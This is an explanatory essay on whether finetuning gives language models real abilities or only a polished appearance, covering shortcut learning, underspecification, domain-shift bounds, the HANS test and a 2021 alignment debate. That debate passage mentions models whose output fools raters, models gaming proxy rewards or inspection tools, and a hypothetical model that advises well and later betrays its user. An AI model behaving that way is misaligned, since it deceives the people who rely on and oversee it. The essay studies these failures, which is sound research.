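# Whether finetuning repairs a language model's abilities or only changes how it appears to perform

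## What is the difference between changing a model's behaviour and closing a capability gap?

Finetuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into a tool for a particular job, such as a summariser or a chat assistant. After a modest amount of finetuning, the output tends to have the right length, tone and layout, and to read as though a competent person had written it. This does not show whether the model has gained the ability to do the job, already had it, or only imitates the style of someone who has it. The difference matters in practice because a model that has learned only the style may fail on kinds of document absent from its training, and its polished prose would give the reader no warning.

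### From predicting text to answering

Nearly every large language model begins with pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, so that it predicts each token from the ones before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, defines the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as the average over the training text of

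$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the weights, x for a sequence of T tokens from the training text, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before position t. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the loss; at a probability of 0.5 it would add about 0.7.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained with finetuning and reinforcement learning, gave only his name and the dates of his presidency.

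The usual first step away from the base model is supervised finetuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. For a summariser, developers gather pairs of a prompt x (an article with a request to summarise it) and an answer y (a good summary). They run the model over each pair and read off the probability that it gives to every token of the reference summary, given the article and the part of the summary that comes earlier. The loss is that of pretraining with the prompt tokens left out, so that the model learns to write answers and not to predict what users will ask:

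$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_{SFT}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here M is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the training pairs. The training program calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step that way: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_{SFT}$, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. It repeats this with the next batch of pairs. The steps are smaller than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, an openly documented model that Lambert uses as his example, the peak learning rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, and for the smaller version the batch shrank from 1,024 rows of 4,096 tokens to 256 prompts. The loss falls only when the model gives the tokens of the reference answer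 a higher probability, and the formula has no separate term for whether the model read the article properly.

Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a second network (the reward model) to predict those preferences. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that score highly, usually with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Lambert describes the reward as a proxy at best for what the developers want. The proxy could be inaccurate for summaries, for example, because a rater who does not check a summary against its source can judge only how it reads.

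### What counts as an ability

A model's behaviour is what it outputs on the inputs it receives. Its ability, or capability, is what it can do with a suitable prompt or after light training, even if it doesn't do so by default. A capability gap is the difference between what a task requires and what the model can do. In Lambert's example, the base model produced the president's name at once but didn't stop after giving it. Training changed the model's behaviour considerably but closed no capability gap, because the model could already answer the question.

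In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek, Jun and colleagues (2021) wanted to detect when Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs, wrote worse code than it could. They therefore needed a definition of capability that did not depend on the model's default output. They propose that a model is capable of a task X if it has the capacity, possibly latent, to perform X, and they give two conditions, either of which is enough to establish this. The first is that someone can make the model perform X by rewording the prompt, by finetuning it on far less data than pretraining used, by "model surgery" (directly altering the network), or by another technique that draws on capabilities the model already has. The second is that the model is capable of some other task Y that it could not do without doing X.

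Finetuning looks out of place on that list, since it changes the model. The reasoning, which Chen and colleagues leave implicit, is presumably one of quantity. A few thousand articles with summaries contain very little of what summarising takes. They do not hold the grammar of English, or the knowledge that a chancellor may run a government or a university. If a model summarises well after training on them, most of what it draws on must have come from pretraining, and the examples did little more than pick out one of its many ways of continuing a text. (The superficial alignment hypothesis generalises the thought: nearly all knowledge and ability comes from pretraining, and later training mainly selects a style and format.)

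*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) provides some experimental support. It reports finetuning a model on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical vocabulary in which every term has an identifier. The model reached 100 per cent accuracy on terms of which it had some latent knowledge before finetuning, and 60 per cent on the others. It also learned the partly known terms about twice as fast early on, at 21.1 against 9.7 per cent per epoch (one pass through the data), and finished learning them by epoch 10, while it was still acquiring the others through epoch 20. Quick learning therefore does seem to be a sign of prior knowledge. But finetuning also taught the model many identifiers of which it had shown no trace, so success after finetuning proves little on its own. Success is stronger evidence of prior knowledge when it takes less training. Skills such as summarising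 may also behave differently from identifiers, which have to be memorised.

The definition also has weaknesses. Chen and colleagues don't quantify "far less data", and their clause about other techniques assumes that one can already distinguish drawing on a capability from adding one. They acknowledge in a footnote that the definition has problems but don't resolve them. Lambert's figures show why the missing number matters. The makers of DeepSeek R1, a model known for its step-by-step reasoning, used about 147,000 hours of processor time for its reinforcement learning, roughly 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model, and the share has since been growing across the industry. Lambert thinks the view that later training is pure elicitation, meaning that it only brings out unused abilities, is likely to hold only for lighter training recipes. Training a summariser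 on some thousands of examples is well within that category.

Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex could write better code than it sometimes produced, because the quality of its code depended on the examples in its prompt. They placed three worked examples before each of 158 programming problems, either correct ones or ones with a subtle bug such as an off-by-one error. The same model wrote worse code after the buggy examples. The difference grew with the size of the model, and an explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

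They also raise an objection to their own reading. If buggy prompts were too unfamiliar to the model, it might be unable to write good code *after such prompts*, whatever it could do elsewhere. They think this unlikely, because the public code Codex trained on is full of such bugs. The objection applies more strongly to finetuned models, though. An ability shown on one kind of input may not extend to another, so a model that summarises news well still has to be tested on court rulings.

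Other definitions are stricter. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability is present only if the model's average score, over a range of similar questions and prompt wordings, stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small rephrasings. An ability that doesn't meet this standard by default but can be brought out by prompting or steering is latent, and one that requires explicit training is absent. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise treats capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test items. It warns that a single failed item doesn't show that a capability is missing, since the failure may come from ambiguous wording or an error in parsing the answer. Both kinds of standard are useful for a finetuned summariser, because the looser one from Chen and colleagues tests whether the ability exists at all, while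 the stricter ones test whether a user can rely on it.

Saying that a language model "can" do something means little without a limit on the resources used. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that these models assign a nonzero probability to a vast number of token sequences, so in the strict mathematical sense a model "can" produce many outputs that nobody will ever see. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce within a finite amount of sampling, search and training. In their terms, training is elicitation if it makes behaviours already in this set more frequent, and capability creation if it enlarges the set.

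Elicitation in this sense can look dramatic. Suppose that reinforcement learning maximises a reward R while a penalty of strength β holds the model near its original distribution $p_0$. Li and Liu show that under the best resulting distribution q, any two answers a and b to a prompt x satisfy

$$\log \frac{q(a \mid x)}{q(b \mid x)} = \log \frac{p_0(a \mid x)}{p_0(b \mid x)} + \frac{R(x,a) - R(x,b)}{\beta}$$

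Suppose a base model writes an accurate summary once in fifty attempts, and the reward for accurate summaries is 6β higher than for all others. Finetuning then moves the odds of an accurate summary from 49 to 1 against to about 8 to 1 in favour, so the success rate rises from 2 per cent to 89 per cent. Someone who saw only the default output would think the model had learned to summarise. But the base model could already write accurate summaries, and a hundred samples from it would probably have included at least one.

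### Three explanations of a better score

Lambert reports that OLMoE Instruct, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from 35 to 48 on an average of popular benchmarks after its makers revised its post-training and left most of its pretraining unchanged. He sees this as an example of elicitation, and he may well be right. But Li and Liu insist that we can't tell from a performance gain alone what produced it.

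Suppose developers finetune a base model on several thousand newspaper articles with reference summaries. Before finetuning, the model tends to continue the article. Afterwards, it writes a tidy three-sentence summary, and readers rate its output far higher. At least three things could explain the change.

Finetuning may have brought out an ability that the base model already had but rarely used. If so, the base model could already summarise an article, for example when "TL;DR" followed it, and training made summarising the default. Strictly speaking, there was then no capability gap to close, because training only changed how often the model summarised.

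Finetuning may instead have taught the model a missing ability. If the base model lost track of who said what in articles quoting more than a few people, under every prompt anyone tried, and the finetuned model attributes quotations correctly in articles it has never seen, then training closed a capability gap. Li and Liu place the boundary between changing behaviour and closing a gap roughly where the training examples call for answers that the base model gave almost no probability.

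The remaining possibility is that only the appearance improved. In this case, the model has learned to write three neutral sentences that restate the opening paragraph, which works for news because reporters put the main point first. But when a court ruling opens with the claimant's allegations and gives its decision on the last page, the model reports the allegations as the outcome. The summary looks as good as the others but is unfaithful, meaning that it states something its source does not support, so finetuning has not closed the capability gap.

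A single round of finetuning can do all of these at once, for different parts of the task. Lambert objects to dismissing RLHF as "just style", because the way an answer presents information is part of its use to the reader. He also describes how, in 2023, Alibaba's Qwen team applied direct preference optimization, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reported that human raters liked the results better while benchmark scores fell. The lower scores do not necessarily mean that the models lost an ability, since a chattier style can itself reduce benchmark scores, but they do show that human approval can rise without a matching rise in measured skill.

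### Why a held-out test can miss the problem

A summariser that has improved only in appearance differs from an overfitted one in a way that matters for testing. Overfitting, in the ordinary sense, means that a model fits the quirks of its training examples, in the extreme by memorising them. Its loss on those examples keeps falling while its loss on fresh ones rises. Developers guard against this with a held-out test, in which they set aside part of the data before training and score the model on it afterwards. They can detect a model that has memorised its training articles because it does badly on the ones set aside.

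The summariser that relies on opening paragraphs passes the same check. The held-out articles come from the same newspapers as the training articles and follow the same convention, so the rule raises both scores. The rule is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. A larger held-out set from the same source would only measure the same good result more precisely. This is a hidden failure, one that the tests used during finetuning do not reveal. To expose it, developers need documents from an unseen domain, a kind of input absent from the finetuning data.

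*Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) reports a small experiment on this distinction using sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. For each target domain, the researchers fitted a linear model to predict the sentiment models' accuracy there from their accuracy in the source domain and their results on tests of eight capabilities. The capability tests were a strong signal of how well the models generalised, and helped most with domains more distant from the source. On some capabilities, however, the models that scored better generalised worse. The paper calls the experiment exploratory, and classifying sentiment is much simpler than summarising, but the result does suggest that accuracy in the source domain leaves out part of what determines performance elsewhere.

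## How does the argument run, and who has made its parts?

The case for distrusting a finetuned summariser rests on a mismatch between what finetuning rewards and what users need. Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place, so any complete version is a reconstruction. Most of the parts come from a 2021 discussion among researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The discussion began when Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed that the field practise on existing language models. Some of the participants' points need adapting, because several had in mind future systems far more capable than people and none wrote about court rulings.

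### The premises and the conclusion

1. Finetuning rewards output that matches the example answers or pleases a rater, however the model produced it. This describes the usual methods and is not an empirical finding.
2. Many internal procedures yield output that scores about equally well on the finetuning data, and they can give different results on other inputs. In the abstract this is a mathematical commonplace, because countless rules fit any finite set of examples. Whether a real network could arrive at several of them from its pretrained state is an empirical matter.
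3. Training favours the procedure that is cheapest to reach, and the cheapest need not be the skill the developers intended. This is empirical, and most of the disagreement is about it.
4. Developers test the model on documents from the domain that supplied the training data. This is an empirical claim about practice, and a developer can make it false by testing more widely.

Therefore, success on these tests is weak evidence that the model will succeed in unseen domains.

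"Cheapest" here means roughly the procedure that lowers the loss soonest, with the smallest change to the weights. The conclusion concerns evidence, so it doesn't predict that any particular model will fail. Nor does it make the tests worthless. Suppose that before testing, a developer puts the chance that a model has the intended skill at 50 per cent, the chance that it relies on a shortcut that works for news at 20 per cent, and the chance that it can do neither at 30 per cent. A model with the skill or the shortcut passes a news test 95 per cent of the time, and an incompetent one 5 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which passes has the skill is

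$$P(\text{skill} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05} \approx 0.70$$

The developer should now be more confident that the model has the skill, because the test has nearly ruled out incompetence. But the chance of a shortcut has also risen, from 20 to 28 per cent, and the odds of skill against shortcut are still 2.5 to 1. Those odds come entirely from what the developer believed before the test about which procedure training would favour.

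### What the reward leaves out

In some tasks the reward and the goal are the same thing. Cotra gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go and is trained on whether it wins or loses, which a computer can determine exactly. She calls tasks such as summarising and giving advice "fuzzy", because nobody can write an algorithm that scores them adequately. Developers have to rely on human examples or ratings for these tasks.

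John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that the most likely failure of her proposal was a system whose output looks good to its human supervisors without being good. He expected projects that judged their success entirely by human feedback to produce the most impressive demonstrations, since output that appeals to raters will appeal to investors too. He compared the rater to a business owner who asks a lawyer for a contract. The owner knows roughly what the contract should achieve but can't tell from the text whether it will. Rohin Shah, another researcher, suggested giving the judge more time, because an owner who studied the relevant law for a year might do as well as an expert. This would cost too much in ordinary business, but Shah hoped that AI systems could approximate it by dividing the judging among many simulated helpers. Wentworth doubted that many helpers who each think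 briefly would match one person thinking for a long time.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay written after the release of ChatGPT, contains a later form of the objection. It grants that RLHF works fairly well for current models, but argues that the method depends on human supervision, which people won't be able to provide reliably for superhuman models. A similar problem can arise much sooner with summaries. Checking a summary of a sixty-page ruling against its source may take two hours, so a hurried rater can give an unfaithful summary a high score even when the model isn't superhuman.

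Better raters would answer Wentworth's objection but leave much of the reconstructed argument unanswered. Suppose a tireless lawyer checks every training summary against its source article. If the opening paragraph of each article contains the main point, a model that follows the rule of restating the opening still earns full marks. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, made the general point when discussing Go that a training signal nothing can corrupt solves some of the problems of alignment, but not all.

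Shah said it would help if whoever gives the feedback could see how a model reasons, because they could then select models that get the right answer for the right reason. Cotra was wary of using the inspection tools then available in training, because a model trained to look good under such a tool may become good only at that. She preferred to keep the tools out of training and use them as an independent check.

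### Which procedure training picks

Cotra described much theoretical work on alignment as planning for the worst case. If several ways of generalising fit the training data equally well, the theorist assumes that the model will adopt the one that is worst for people. When she called this assumption "pessimal", Yudkowsky replied that it aptly described humanity's whole experience with machine learning. He made an exception only for generalising in the weak sense of getting one new example from the same distribution right, as opposed to generalising the underlying concept as a person would. A held-out test on news articles measures this weak generalisation, but a user with a court ruling needs the model to have generalised the concept.

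Cotra answered that many machine learning researchers would disagree with him, citing cases in which neural networks generalise much as people do. She hadn't found their arguments very persuasive, but she remained uncertain. The reconstructed argument requires only that training sometimes settles on an unintended procedure and that tests within the domain can't reveal when it has, which is a much weaker assumption than the worst case.

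The simplest procedure that does a job may not be the intended one. A participant in the discussion suggested that a network that gives good advice should be smaller than one that gives good advice now and betrays its user later, so models up to a certain size would be useful and safe. Abram Demski, also an alignment researcher, pointed out that nobody had proved such a result, whether for the simplest program that solves a problem, the smallest circuit or the fastest program. He also mentioned a constructed example in which the smallest circuit does misbehave. The example is theoretical and far removed from summarising news, but it rules out a guarantee that the smallest circuit is safe. For a summariser, the shortcut may even be the simpler procedure, because restating an opening paragraph doesn't require tracking who alleged what or how a dispute ended.

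Whether the third premise holds for a given model also depends partly on what the model knew before finetuning. If the base model can already summarise both rulings and articles, finetuning may have to do little more than make that ability the default, which could be a smaller change than building a new rule about opening paragraphs.

### From hidden knowledge to real ignorance

Cotra's proposal rests on the difference between what a model can do and what it does by default. Her example, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness, and its responses to some prompts suggested that it could use this information. It seemed to her capable of giving better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. By default, though, it continued the prompt as a random internet user might, and the resulting advice could be poor. In this report's terms, she suspected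 that GPT-3 had an unused ability to give good health advice. She later described her aim as finding areas where a model's mediocre performance comes mostly from misalignment rather than from a lack of capability, and added that both terms are fuzzy.

Demski asked how much knowledge there was to bring out, and proposed a spectrum. At one end is a model that has more knowledge than the average person about many subjects but uses it only to imitate people, mistakes included. For example, it represents medical facts separately from the errors that writers make about them. At the other end is a model that is as stupid as it appears. It has learned what people tend to say about medicine but cannot tell good advice from nonsense. Demski thought that GPT-3 lay at some unknown point between the two.

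The first kind of model can be expressed as a formula. Let x be a question, t a possible fact of the matter, w the sort of writer that the model is imitating and y the answer:

$$p(y \mid x, w) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid t, x, w)$$

The first factor is the model's estimate of the truth, and the second is what a writer of that sort would say if t were true. Finetuning on expert answers can leave the first factor unchanged and shift the second from what a careless writer would say to what a careful one would. At the ignorant end, the model has learned the left-hand side directly, as a pattern in what people write, so it has no separate estimate of the truth for finetuning to draw on. Demski concluded that Cotra's project would be "basically doomed" in that case, because someone outside the model would have to supply the judgement of what is true.

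Suppose that forum users give correct advice about rare diseases 40 per cent of the time, and that two models from opposite ends of the spectrum imitate them equally well. The first model contains an estimate of the truth that is right 90 per cent of the time, and the second has no such estimate. Their developers finetune both on doctors' answers about common diseases, then test them on rare ones that were absent from the finetuning data. The first model's accuracy could rise from 40 to nearly 90 per cent. The second now writes like a doctor but is still right about 40 per cent of the time. Both may do very well on common diseases, because finetuning supplied those answers, so a developer who tested only common diseases would think that both models had improved in the same way.

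The same applies to summaries. If a model already represents what a text claims, who claims it and how the matter ends, it can use that representation to summarise a ruling after finetuning on news; without it, the model can only learn what news summaries look like. But a model that has this representation could still learn the opening-paragraph rule during finetuning, because the news examples reward that rule as well. It would then fail to summarise a ruling by default, even though it was able to.

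There are reasons to think pretraining pushes models some way towards the knowing end. To predict which mistake a person will make, it can help to know both the correct answer and how that person goes wrong. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) describes a simpler mechanism. A person answers questions from limited observations, and a computer learns to predict the answers. If the person is inconsistent, the computer's predictions average out the inconsistency and so contain less error than the answers it learned from. The effect is large when the errors are independent. If ten people estimate a dose and each is typically off by 10 milligrams, their average is typically off by about 3.

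A model could gain in this way without representing the truth separately from what people say, so it would fall somewhere in the middle of Demski's spectrum. Averaging does not remove errors that people share. If nine of the ten repeat the same myth about a drug, the average will contain it too. Finetuning might therefore bring out sound answers on some subjects and confident versions of common mistakes on others.

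Demski expected hidden knowledge to be broad. If GPT-3 had hidden medical competence, he would expect similar hidden competence in at least half of all professions with as many members as physics. He cited transfer learning, in which training on one task helps with another, as a reason to think that skills share parts. The participant who had argued from network size expected patchy knowledge, with very strong performance in a few narrow areas and little ability to combine knowledge from different ones. On Demski's view, evidence that finetuning released a real ability to summarise news would also be some evidence about an unseen domain such as rulings, while on the patchy view each domain would need separate evidence. Neither had measurements of GPT-3 that would settle the matter, and the answer may differ between models.

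### When the task is too easy

Charlie Steiner, who also took part, broadly approved of Cotra's proposal, but his main concern was that supervised learning would make the tasks too easy. A developer who wants expert medical advice from GPT-3 can finetune it on a collection of such advice. A slightly more sophisticated method is to train the model to predict both advice and a score for its quality, then ask for high-scoring advice. Steiner worried that the success of such methods would crowd out approaches based on understanding the model. These methods also would not address the harder problem of making a system act sensibly off-distribution, meaning on inputs unlike its training data.

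Cotra replied that supervised learning would not be enough for tasks at which the model could outdo the people supplying the examples. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) had used reinforcement learning to improve on human-written summaries, whereas plain imitation would only have matched them. Steiner accepted much of this but thought supervised learning could broadly replicate the result. He hoped the model would learn a dimension of "goodness" that still holds slightly beyond the quality of any training example.

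Steiner was thinking of better answers, but people who use a finetuned summariser on new kinds of document have the same hope. If the model has learned that a good summary reports what the source establishes, that standard will carry over to rulings. But the model may instead have learned that a good summary restates the opening clearly, and on news the two standards give nearly the same scores.

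Yudkowsky was commenting on methods that help less expert people train a model to an expert standard. Before anyone took a successful experiment as a general solution, he wanted authors to list explicitly the conditions that had held during it but might not hold later. He spoke of five such conditions. For example, the system may have been too weak to model its raters' psychology in detail, the training may have applied only a little optimisation, or the test inputs may have had the same distribution as the training inputs.

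His concern was AI that surpasses human intelligence, but the habit also suits a summariser. The developers of the news model could state that all their test articles were under 1,000 words, put the main point first, described a single event and came from the same few newspapers. A lawyer could see at once that a ruling meets none of these conditions. Li and Liu made a similar point in 2026 when they warned that you can't tell what caused a performance gain from the gain alone, although they were concerned with how to classify the gain, not where it will hold.

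### The replies

Cotra's main reply to such doubts was that researchers should practise on real models because that is how engineering fields learn. Building prototypes would give them experience with human feedback and a chance to find serious problems while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, argued for using small artificial models as well, because many factors act at once in a large experiment and a good result therefore does less to confirm the idea behind it. His point applies to a finetuned summariser, whose higher ratings might come from better reading, better prose or a more suitable length. Cotra agreed that small models are sometimes the sensible choice, but thought that results from large ones were more likely to hold for later systems.

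She also required that the training methods be general. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* argues that if similar tools for assisting human judges worked across several domains, and for people of several skill levels, there would be no particular reason to expect them to stop working once models became slightly better than the best humans. This inference is reasonable, and much stronger than one based on success in a single domain. But it concerns the training method, while the reconstructed argument concerns the trained model. A method might produce a good news summariser from news data and a good legal summariser from legal data, and the news summariser could still misreport court rulings.

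Another reply is that finetuning for summaries had already produced a real gain. Cotra thought Stiennon and colleagues' model was much more useful than raw GPT-3 because it was now using its faculties to help, whereas GPT-3 was playing an improvisation game. Cotra also reports that Yudkowsky, who was sceptical of most alignment research, was "reasonably positive" about the work and wanted more like it. Yudkowsky himself commented that the work did not look inside the model but had at least found a more effective way to apply pressure from outside. Demski expected that training GPT-3 on human feedback would bring out some of its hidden knowledge and make it really more helpful, even if much stayed hidden.

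This reply refutes the claim that finetuning changes only appearances. When the base model could already summarise but seldom did, the improvement is real for people who use the finetuned model on documents like those it was finetuned on. The reply doesn't refute the narrower claim about unseen domains.

Cotra gives another reason not to prioritize reliability. Companies can choose to work in domains where human expertise is strong, but they can't sell a product until it is fairly reliable, so they have their own motive to fix failures. But that motive depends on somebody noticing the failures, and a person who reads the summary because they have no time to read the ruling is unlikely to find out that the summary reports the wrong outcome.

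## Why can a model fit the finetuning data without learning the skill behind it?

The argument for suspecting that a model has fit the finetuning data without learning the skill assumes that different procedures can score about the same on that data, and that training sometimes produces an unintended one. Theory and experiment both support the first assumption. The evidence about which procedure training produces is more mixed, and much of it comes from models that are small by current standards.

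### Many predictors with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training domain. A predictor is a function f from inputs to outputs, and the pipeline is everything that goes into producing one, including the architecture, the data and the held-out test. Let P be the distribution that supplies the training examples, and let

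$$\mathcal{R}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim P}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right]$$

be the predictor's average loss on it. The predictors whose loss is close to the lowest achievable form a set, $\mathcal{F}^*$. If the members of this set treat other kinds of input differently, a test on data from P can't tell the developer which of them the pipeline has returned. The set may well contain a good summariser, but nothing in the pipeline ensures that training will find that one.

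The simplest example in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. It has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. If the difference is 0.2 per day, a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits the data as well as a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. But the first pair predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 4.5 per cent. In the paper's simulation, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting program started.

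They found the same pattern in language models. They pretrained BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words, five times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the data). They then finetuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. The scores of all 100 models had correlations of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human judgements. They also checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for many other professions. Although the models did about equally well on the usual test, the correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

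Ten eye disease classifiers that differed only in their random starting point for finetuning likewise varied more on images from a type of camera not in the training data than on the standard test set.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the shortcut predicts the training data better than the intended rule. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may have reflected things the doctors knew that the photograph didn't otherwise show, in which case the most accurate model for that dataset would use them. Repeating the training can help tell the two apart. Under structural failure, identically trained models should all fail in the same way, whereas under underspecification some should fail and others succeed.

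### An invented example

Suppose that in 98 per cent of news articles the first sentence contains the main point. A rule that copies the first sentence then scores 98 per cent on news. On reports that end with their finding it scores 30 per cent, because only some of them also announce the finding at the top. A real summariser, which works out the main point from the whole text and occasionally gets it wrong, scores 95 per cent on both. (These figures are invented, though researchers have measured how far real summarisers rely on opening sentences.)

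A developer who tests only on news will choose the copying rule, and a larger news test will make that choice more certain. Training on news also favours the copying rule, because it makes fewer errors there. This is closer to what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. If the summariser also scored 98 per cent on news, the task would be underspecified, and the random seed might determine which of the two the model learns.

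Suppose that a share p of the test documents are reports. The copying rule then scores 0.98 − 0.68p, which is below the summariser's 0.95 once p exceeds about 4.4 per cent. If one document in twenty is a report, the summariser would score 95 per cent and the copying rule 94.6, a difference that a developer could easily miss. Scoring the reports separately would be far more informative, because on just 20 reports the copying rule would get about 6 right and the summariser about 19.

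### What a score in one domain can promise about another

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much a classifier's error in a source domain, where it was trained, can tell us about its error in a different target domain. Their result covers tasks with two possible labels, and so doesn't apply directly to writing summaries. For a classifier h from a class of possible classifiers $\mathcal{H}$, it states that

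$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{D}_S, \mathcal{D}_T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the share of target inputs that $h$ gets wrong, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of source inputs that it gets wrong. A held-out test measures $\varepsilon_S(h)$.

The divergence d measures how different the two domains are with respect to this class of classifiers. For any two classifiers in the class, the rate at which they disagree may differ between the source and target domains. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs.

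The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the classifier with the lowest combined error on the two domains. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well in both domains, so training on the source alone is unlikely to produce one that does well on the target.

The proof is short. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target domain. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source domain by at most ½d. And their disagreement in the source domain can't exceed the sum of their source errors, because two classifiers can disagree about a label only when one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. (The published version also has a term for the uncertainty in estimating d from finite samples.)

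In the invented example, suppose the copying rule and the summariser decide whether a given statement is a document's main point, with the same error rates as before, and are the only two classifiers in the class. The summariser has the lower combined error, so λ is 5 + 5 = 10 per cent. The two can disagree on at most 7 per cent of news articles and must disagree on at least 65 per cent of reports, so half the divergence is at least 65 − 7 = 58 points. If it is exactly 58, the bound for the copying rule is 2 + 58 + 10 = 70 per cent, which is its true error on reports. The bound for the summariser is 5 + 58 + 10 = 73 per cent, although its true error is only 5 per cent.

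The bound holds for both classifiers but is useless for choosing between them, because the divergence and λ are the same for every classifier in the class. Only the source error differs, and it is lower for the copying rule.

A developer can estimate how far apart two domains are without task labels by training a classifier to tell their documents apart. If it misclassified only 1 per cent of news articles and 1 per cent of court rulings, the estimated divergence would be 1.96 out of a possible 2. The bound uses a more complex measure of divergence, which is usually at least as large. Half of 1.96 is already 0.98, so the bound would allow almost any error rate on rulings. Estimating λ is harder because it requires labelled examples from the target domain. A model's actual error rate can be far below the bound, but a good score on news does not by itself guarantee a good score on rulings.

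### Word overlap and the HANS test

Researchers had already found language models using a shortcut of this kind in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI, the standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, would answer yes whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

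Training on MNLI favours the rule, because 2,158 training examples support it and only 261 contradict it, making it right 89 per cent of the time when it applies. About half of the contradicting examples have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could get those right with another shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to check whether models rely on word overlap or two narrower versions of the same shortcut. It has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each, and the shortcut gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong one in the rest. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, did well on MNLI itself and were nearly perfect on the HANS examples where the shortcut works. Where it fails, their accuracy was mostly below 10 per cent, although guessing would have given 50. BERT scored zero on pairs that swap subject and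 object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Paid online workers averaged 76 per cent on a sample of HANS and did about equally well on both kinds of example, so they found the test hard, but their errors didn't follow the shortcut. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent.

BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed. Earlier work had found that it was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the model most likely had this information but that training on MNLI had not taught it how to use it, which would make the failure a case of unused ability. They then added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8 per cent, and BERT performed very well on HANS. Its MNLI score barely changed, from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent. BERT therefore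 did not need the shortcut to reach its MNLI score, and the original training data could be fitted with or without it.

The repair was incomplete. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, BERT handled several of them correctly but scored zero on passive sentences where the hypothesis did follow from the premise. The added data still included many passive sentences where the hypothesis did not follow, so BERT may have replaced one shortcut with another by learning that a passive premise never implies anything.

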